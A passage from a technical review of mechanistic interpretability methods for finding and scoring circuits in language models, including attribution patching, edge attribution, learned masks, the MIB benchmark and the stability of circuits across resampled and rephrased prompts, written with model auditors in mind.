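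Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, partly because of the Pythia result on natural text, where that logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes this to later layers making up for the missing heads. A simpler explanation is that the competing logits fell almost as far as the correct one, since a drop shared by all tokens does not change their probabilities. Loss is log Σ_t exp(logit_t) minus the correct token's logit, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that this cluster of heads matters.

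OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Xu's clustering initially found almost no structure in the model on natural text. Xu then sorted the prompts by the experts they used and found a cluster of 22 heads within one set of 637 prompts. The clustering on this set matched known head types three standard deviations better than clustering on random splits of the prompts. But ablating the 22 heads improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other prompts. Xu concludes that clustering can propose a circuit but not confirm one. That seems right, although this failure comes from one mixture-of-experts model and only zero ablation.

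### One run per component

Single ablation and activation patching measure a component's effect by changing it. For a component n and output measure m,

I(n) = m(clean run with n replaced) − m(clean run)

Patching each head in a model with 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes for one pair of prompts. The analyst also needs one clean run and one run on the partner prompt to record the replacement values, for a total of 1,026. With 200 pairs, the total is 205,200. Patching each head separately at every position in a 15-token prompt raises it to about 3.1 million. Patching individual neurons takes far more runs. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Zero ablation needs no partner prompt but still requires a run for each component.

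This is the standard that methods using less compute are meant to match, but it can also be wrong. If a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is zero. Averaging absolute effects fixes that, but it does not help much with a component that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw this with components that responded only to a particular name.

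Every run also leaves all other components in place, including any backups, and later components may adjust their outputs to restore part of what was lost (self-repair). Testing every pair of the 1,024 heads would reveal some of these cases but would require 523,776 runs per prompt.

### Attribution patching

A gradient can estimate all of those single-component runs at once. Let a be a component's activation in the clean run and a′ its replacement. Treat the output measure m as a function of this activation and approximate it with a straight line at a:

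m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Subtracting m(a) gives the attribution patching estimate:

Î(n) = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The forward passes on the two prompts give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient. This takes three passes per pair, whereas patching 1,024 heads one at a time takes 1,026. Since a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the method is roughly 250 times faster. The same calculation can score connections between components.

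The estimate is reliable only if the slope at a is representative of the slope along the path from a to a′. For example, a head might divide its attention between the correct name and one other token. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so the weight on the name is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the name's query–key score minus the other token's. Suppose the logit difference is m(z) = 4σ(z) and patching the query changes z from 6 to −2.

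- True effect: m(−2) − m(6) = 0.48 − 3.99 = −3.51
- Gradient at z = 6: 4σ(6)(1 − σ(6)) = 0.0099
- Attribution patching: (−2 − 6) × 0.0099 = −0.08

Replacing the query removes nearly the whole logit difference, but the estimate captures only 2% of this effect. At z = 6, the head already puts 99.8% of its attention on the name, so the function is saturated and a small change in z makes little difference. An analyst using this ranking would probably discard the query because the head's attention is so concentrated.

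The estimate can also be too high. If z starts at 0, where the slope is steepest, and the patch moves it to 8, the estimate is 8 while the true effect is 2. Actually patching the top-ranked components exposes this kind of error.

### Correcting the gradient

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from the original activation to the replacement:

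IG = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

In the example, four evenly spaced points on the path are z = 5, 3, 1 and −1. The gradients there are 0.027, 0.181, 0.786 and 0.786. Multiplying their average, 0.445, by −8 gives −3.56, close to the true −3.51. With more points, the result converges on the exact effect of replacing that one component. But using a separate path for every component would bring back the computation that the gradient was meant to avoid. Moving many components along a shared path takes less computation, but it no longer measures the effect of changing one component alone.

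Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, deals with saturated attention more directly. It calculates the new attention weights after a query or key is patched, and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example, the weight on the name falls from 0.998 to 0.119. Multiplying this change of −0.878 by the gradient of 4 with respect to the weight gives −3.51. This result is exact because m is linear in the attention weight, but in a real model, later layers add some error. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

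AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11%, the two estimates cancel and the neuron scores zero. To prevent this, AtP* runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. The example neuron scores 2.0 when the later layer is blocked, so its average is above zero.

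In Pythia-12B, blocking layers recovered three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation does not explain its underestimate.

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative outside the AtP* family, and the attention correction helped further. Results were only somewhat worse when they paired two unrelated passages of ordinary text, which is encouraging for audits without clean contrasts. They are less confident about patching whole layers, where the changes are larger and a linear approximation is less accurate. Averaging over many prompt pairs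 reduces cancellation problems, so in that case they recommend the attention correction alone for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

After scoring every component, the analyst patches the top-ranked ones individually and discards the false positives. To check for components the ranking missed, the analyst patches random subsets of the rest. Each remaining component's individual effect is estimated as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed. This check assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is weakest for components that can substitute for one another.

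### A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) needs no partner prompt. Like direct logit attribution, LTP starts with the answer's unembedding vector. It then carries that vector backward through the model, replacing each attention head and neuron with a linear approximation that uses the activations from the forward pass. This gives a target vector for each point in the residual stream, adjusted for what later layers will do. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

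Two tests compared several rankings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's heads and neurons on factual sentences and on IOI. One test zeroed components from the top of each ranking downward, which should make the answer's probability fall quickly. The other kept only the top components, which should preserve the probability. The totals below are the second result minus the first, each averaged over different numbers of components and expressed as a percentage of the intact model's probability.

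| Ranking | Facts | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gradient alone | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Size of each head's activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |

On IOI, the best ranking used only the size of each head's activation and ignored the answer. Its success may be due in part to ranking heads together with other components. Heads make up about 0.2% of the components, so a ranking that puts them first restores all the attention in the model almost immediately. The zeroing test barely distinguished the methods, because every ranking except the random one destroyed the answer almost at once.

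LTP's score of 123.5 warrants the same caution as a circuit score above 1, because LTP ranks the components that oppose the answer lower, so they are restored later. On IOI, the answer's probability rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as those components were restored. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that LTP misses suppressive mechanisms such as the negative name movers, since it traces the answer's logit and ignores competing tokens.

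Their comparison with exact patching is more informative for an auditor. They scored all 1,024 heads with both methods on 200 IOI prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. For every head with a real effect, LTP and patching gave the same result on whether the head helped or hurt. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had negligible effects, so their order is mostly noise. The six disagreements in the top 20 matter more, and finding them required exact patching, the more compute-intensive method.

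### Neurons as the unit of analysis

These methods can score any component, but a score is of little use if nobody can say what the component does. The main objection to neurons was that researchers kept finding ones that responded to unrelated things, most famously a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder has to trust it as well as the model being audited.

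Opinion on neurons has shifted quickly during 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used gradients to trace circuits through them. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

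In November, Goodfire published measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is not a hard test. In a more demanding test, simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it when the neuron was strongly active.

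*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published the same month, addressed the older objection by separating what activates a neuron from what it writes. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The triggers are unrelated, but the neuron writes "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact still usually required changing many neurons, so a readable neuron may be only a small part of an explanation. *Part 2*, a companion post, tests neurons in safety work, including audits.

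A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Goodfire's figure comes from one model and leaves out the "shared expert", an MLP block that runs on every token. Neurons are now a reasonable unit for auditors to rank, provided the behaviour depends on few enough of them to inspect.

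The table compares the methods for a 32-layer model with 1,024 heads. The compute figures are for one prompt or pair of prompts and exclude any follow-up patching.

| Method | Cost | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward pass | Which tokens a head reads from | What the head writes, or whether it affects the answer |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward pass | How much a component's output raises or lowers the answer's logit directly | Effects through later components |
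| LOCOS | 1 forward pass | Which heads write the answer while reading a given passage | Indirect effects, or which head in the set matters individually |
| Co-activation grouping | 1 forward pass, plus 7 for the ablation test | Which heads become focused on the same prompts | That a group affects the output, unless it passes the ablation test |
| Single ablation or activation patching | About 1,026 forward passes | The effect of replacing one component while the rest keep running | The importance of a component that others can replace |
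| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | An estimate of every patching result | Large effects where the response is saturated or opposing effects cancel |
| Integrated gradients | About 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point on a shared path | Effects that a single gradient misses through saturation | The exact effect of one component, unless it has its own path |
| AtP* | Under 4 forward passes, about 33 backward | Many of the components that attribution patching underrates | That no important component is missing, without a further check |
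| LTP | 1 forward pass, 1 backward | Direct and approximate indirect support for the answer, without a partner prompt | Mechanisms that work by suppressing other answers |

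## Assembling a circuit and scoring its faithfulness

A ranking of components does not determine how many to include in the circuit or how they connect. Because all components share the residual stream, each has a possible connection, or edge, to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The edge count grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with seven times as many heads has about fifty times as many edges.

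To test a circuit made of edges, an analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and lets clean information travel only along the circuit's edges. Each component v then receives the input

Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where z_u is the output of an earlier component u in this run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. If every i is 1, this is an ordinary clean run. If every i is 0, it reproduces the corrupted run. The normalized score f(C) then gives the share of the gap between the two that the circuit recovers.

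### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole model and deletes edges that make little difference. The analyst supplies pairs of prompts and a threshold τ.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Let the circuit H contain all the edges, and order the components from the output back to the input.
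3. Go to the next component v. For one of the edges entering it, replace the clean contribution with the saved corrupted one.
4. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's.
5. If the increase is below τ, delete the edge from H for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every edge entering v, then for every remaining component, and return H.

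In one test task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.01, two hundred deletions that each add 0.009 raise the divergence by 1.8. The order of the search can also matter, because if two edges have the same effect, ACDC may delete the first it reaches and keep the second. ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers in the IOI task. When the search used logit difference, deleting a head that lowers the right answer's logit looked like an improvement, and when it used KL divergence, it kept these heads only at very small thresholds. ACDC also needs a separate run for every edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

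### Scoring all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids those runs by applying the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The same three passes as before produce all the vectors, and each edge then requires one dot product.

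To handle flat responses such as saturated attention, Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Five steps were enough in their experiments. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. On the clean prompt the intact model's output matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

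The analyst still has to turn the scores into a connected graph. The simplest way is to take the n edges with the largest absolute scores, but Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search. With either method, they then removed every component without a route in or out. A head with no incoming edges receives only corrupted inputs, so its output is the same as in the corrupted run.

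On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits at 100 and 200 edges contained so many disconnected heads that this clean-up removed everything. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although the task depends on it, while EAP-IG ranked that edge highly. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's, but neither method always matched exact patching. On IOI, circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used logit difference.

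EAP-IG did better than EAP because it more accurately ranked the top 50 or so edges, which are the ones used to build a small circuit. Over all the edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the ranking by exact patching effects.

These methods usually give an edge one score for the whole prompt, which can hide what happens at individual tokens. If a head raises the logit difference by 1.5 through its output at the second "John" and lowers it by 1.4 through its output at the last word, its total is 0.1, so it may drop out of the circuit even though it matters in both places. Position-aware circuit discovery (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, ACL 2025) scores edges separately at each position. Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the method uses a schema that divides each prompt into spans by role, such as "first name" or "repeated name". A language model can write the schema.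 The resulting circuits offered a better trade-off between size and faithfulness, but an audit that uses them also depends on whether the spans make sense.

### Learning which parts to keep

All of the scores above treat edges more or less separately. A learned mask chooses them together. Each edge or component gets a number α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a mixture of α times its normal output and 1 − α times its corrupted output. Gradient descent adjusts the α values to minimize

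task loss + λ × (number of parts kept)

while the model's own weights stay fixed. Edge pruning, a method that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for edges and finally rounds the mask to zeros and ones. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit, but the analyst has to train a new mask for every size, and the training can be unstable.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, remove the λ term. Their method, MAttr, learns one score s for each part. At every training step it draws a random budget k and sets

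α = σ(s + c), with c chosen so that the α values sum to k

If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the budget is 1, c is about −1.11 and the α values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. At a budget of 1.5, the α values rise to 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Raising the budget never lowers any part's α, so a single training run produces a ranking from which the analyst can select a circuit of any size.

A mask can also select a small set of heads rather than a whole circuit. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three models ten labelled tokens and, on some runs, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". One mask selected heads whose outputs, copied from an altered run into an unaltered one, would make the model report a position. A second mask selected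 heads that would suppress the report when their outputs were copied in the other direction. Training used strictly binary masks of k heads in the forward pass and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradients.

Zou and colleagues compared each mask with ten random sets of k heads from the same layers. The chosen heads began to clearly outperform the random ones between k = 16 and k = 32, so the team used 32. That is 2.8% to 4.2% of all the heads in these models. The search covered only a few middle layers, so 32 heads were 14% of the candidates in Qwen3-4B and 25% in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

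The two 32-head masks share 18 heads in Qwen and in Gemma, and 16 in Llama. Two random sets of that size would share about 5 in Qwen and 8 in the others, so the overlap is well above chance, but nearly half the heads change with the direction of the test. An auditor could cite the masks as evidence of what each set of heads does together, but they are poor evidence about any particular head. Because the rest of the model kept running, they also do not show that 32 heads can produce the behaviour alone.

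### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers had often judged automated methods by how many components their circuits shared with a circuit found by hand. EAP does well on this test but still failed on subject–verb agreement.

Hanna and colleagues ran circuits on each other's tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In one task, the model names the country of a capital city. In another, it names the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The circuits for these two tasks have an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

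Overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, but one circuit may be faithful on the other's task even if the reverse is not true. If one circuit has 60 components and another has the same 60 plus 40 more, their overlap is 0.6. The larger one may well do the smaller one's task, while the smaller one lacks 40 components that the other task may need. The category circuit was much larger than the others. But size is not enough to predict whether circuits will work on each other's tasks, and neither is overlap. Two versions of the later-year task had an overlap of 0.64, and their circuits worked well in both directions.

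Across all the pairs, overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Most of that correlation comes from circuits that share almost everything or almost nothing. In the middle of the range, a missing edge might be trivial, or it might be important, like the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Hand-made reference circuits can also be wrong. The one for IOI, which has 1,041 edges, overshot the full model in Miller and colleagues' edge-ablation test.

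### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores circuits by faithfulness on a common set of tasks. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions from the Easy and Challenge sets of the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark uses a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

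Each entry supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose method A has a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, and method B has 0.5 over the smaller half of the range and 1.7 over the larger half. Method B scores better on CPR (1.1 to 0.9), but method A scores better on CMD (0.1 to 0.6) because its circuits behave more like the model.

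Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 shared task to compete on these measures. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues averaged the edge scores from EAP and two forms of EAP-IG, used EAP-IG scores as a starting point for edge pruning, and tried combining the two approaches. Nikankin's team discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of the data, and controlled the share of edges with positive scores. Brunello's team scored entire paths from input to output. The table gives some of the results that Arad and colleagues report.

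| Method | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Llama-3.1 on ARC Challenge | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, Llama-3.1 on ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| Mondorf's hybrid | 0.03 | – | 2.43 | – |
| Nikankin's sign filtering | 0.02 | – | 1.89 | – |
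| Brunello's path scoring | 0.02 | – | 2.24 | – |

The random scores are consistent with a ranking whose faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the model, then rises linearly to 1. Such a ranking has a CMD of exactly 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25.

On GPT-2, the serious methods have nearly the same CMD but differ more in CPR. On ARC Challenge, plain EAP has the best CMD in the table and EAP-IG on inputs has the best CPR. A method that does well on one task may also do poorly on another. Nikankin's method had a CMD of 0.01 for Llama on IOI but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP had 0.09, although that test has only 50 questions. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. *CircuitKIT* points out that a different ablation method can reverse the ranking, so these comparisons hold only for counterfactual replacement values.

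For GPT-2 on IOI, the row for EAP-IG on inputs lists a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores must describe different circuits, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, and a circuit with a CPR of 1.85 would have a CMD of at least 0.85. The difference probably comes from how the edges were sorted. Sorting by signed score favours edges that support the right answer, while sorting by absolute score also keeps important edges that work against it. An auditor who quotes both figures for "the EAP-IG circuit" would be wrongly attributing them to a single circuit.

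### Leaderboard scores above 1

MAttr took first place on the official MIB leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits prefer the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. This is a remarkable result for a method that looks for helpful components, but it is strange for a description of the model because the circuits exaggerate the model's preference.

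Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others, and that CPR gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges, the ones a person might hope to read, account for only about 5% of the area. They propose an additional measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and spaces the sizes logarithmically. MAttr's lead over integrated gradients shrinks or disappears on compactness, depending on the kind of component.

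Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, re-scored MAttr's published circuits alongside those of their own method, JuntaLearner, which also learns a ranking by gradient descent. Over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, the values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which gives an average CMD of 0.24 against 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that random edges scored in the shared task, although MAttr's circuits consist of whole components and were scored on the public test set. The comparison comes from a competitor, but the cause of MAttr's poor CMD is easy to check: most of its lead on CPR comes from the part of the curve above 1.

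CMD does not solve the problem of size. In another comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one ranking worked from the smallest circuits onward, while a second recovered nothing until it included about 1% of the components and then overshot. The second ranking did better on both CPR and CMD. On a score that weights sizes logarithmically and gives no credit above 1, the first did better, with 0.76 against 0.59.

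They also measured two properties that faithfulness leaves out. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the analyst patches the circuit itself, and "net" is that share minus the average damage to other tasks. The table shows averages over five tasks and three models, using the logarithmic weighting.

| Ranking of heads | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
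| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The rankings for patching and the two gradient methods use signed scores. The ranking for MAttr, which is trained to keep the useful parts, does not. MAttr nearly ties for first on faithfulness but falls behind on the other two measures, which matter more to an auditor who wants to know whether a set of heads is responsible for a behaviour and for little else. Patching heads one at a time does about as well as the best learned ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching took 97 minutes for the slowest task, while training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. This difference would rarely matter in an audit of a single behaviour.

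Choosing among methods therefore requires a score that identifies a good circuit when a search finds one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the score does this, using models whose circuits are known in advance.

### Accurate circuits that the model does not use

A circuit can match the model's performance and still work differently inside. The clearest examples come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and a 2026 replication. The original study used learned masks to prune small language models, trained to have mostly zero weights, down to circuits for single tasks. The replication confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller than those from ordinary models and that a person could follow them. It then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

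One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The replication changed the targets to nonsense, so that the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still assembled a circuit from whatever parts were available. The circuit had about 30 nodes (single activations) and was right more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes, so a large circuit is some warning that the model may not have learned the task.

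The circuit for the real task was also misleading. In the original model, a head attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words, which still works because the only remaining value nodes respond to names. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend to the name. Other nodes changed meaning. For example, one responded to male names in the original model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

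The most worrying result for an auditor came from testing circuits on new prompts. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could do equally well by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached a low loss, but many of these produced circuits that used only this shortcut and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut.

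The final normalization layer, which rescales the residual stream, may be part of the cause. After pruning removes most of the stream's contents, the layer amplifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. It also improved performance on the same-gender prompts in the larger model but worsened it in the smaller one. Some of the failures may also come from the replication's use of zero ablation.

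Most models that auditors receive have dense weights, so the results don't show how often their circuits fail in these ways. But the lesson about pruning still applies, because any combination of parts that gives the right answers will score well in the search. The ACDC experiments raised a similar concern. Mask learning with zero ablation made some progress even on a network with its training undone, though it did much better on the trained one. Training a mask to match the full model's output distribution, instead of the correct answers, rules out the nonsense task, but the circuit can still produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. To detect this, an auditor can compare each retained component's activations and attention in the circuit with those in the intact model, and then run the circuit and the model on prompts for which a shortcut would give a different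 answer.

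## Checking that a circuit is stable, unique and statistically supported

A circuit search uses a limited number of prompts, so its result is an estimate, and another sample of the same kind of prompts might give a different circuit. Even a circuit that is found in every sample may be one of many that would pass the same test. A good score also means little if the method would produce one on a network with no circuit to find.

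### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They ran EAP-IG and related gradient methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI, subject–verb agreement and the later-year task. They resampled the data 100 times using the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole circuit search on each resample.

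| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Overlap means the same as in Hanna and colleagues' comparisons, so two 100-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 edges. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

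Bootstrapping the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones. This is odd because averages over equally many fresh and bootstrapped prompts should vary by about the same amount, so the datasets may have differed in size. The paraphrase row also leaves out subject–verb agreement, which makes the rows hard to compare.

Much of the instability comes from variation in the scores of individual edges. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but small changes in score still move edges near the search's cut-off in and out of the circuit.

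The method's settings also affect which circuit it finds. On the later-year task, seven versions of the method gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of them had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. An auditor comparing only the errors would have had no reason to suspect that the circuits were so different. The results for the other two tasks on this model are less worrying, because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and an auditor would have rejected them anyway.

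Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the problem to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Let a_k be an activation after k of K steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and g_k the gradient at that point. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step:

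- EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ_k g_k
- CEAP: Σ_k g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, one activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while its gradients are 1, 0 and 1. It changes the output by 0.67, which is also its CEAP score, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise (5/3) by the average gradient (2/3) and gives 1.11. A second activation rises by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3. It changes the output by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important activation higher.

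Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts on each of four models. Circuits scored with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those scored with EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful to the model.

### Rephrasing the prompts

Differences between circuits that come from prompt wording are harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits across templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

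In one case, they took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but with the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form led by 0.22. Running the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt worked much better. The right form led by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. The two circuits had over 700 edges each and an overlap of only 0.126.

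Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, and the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding one impossible. The evidence is too weak to support that, because the comparisons on these tasks cover only two small models, and a circuit from a single prompt is noisier than one from an average. Méloux and colleagues, who searched over whole datasets, got fairly similar circuits after paraphrasing. Training models with mostly zero weights does not seem to make circuits more similar across templates, though. When the task was to close a quotation in code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of similar quality.

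Auditors should score a circuit separately on each template and test it on templates not used in the search. The circuit a model uses to refuse a direct question may differ from the one it uses to refuse the same question inside a story.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

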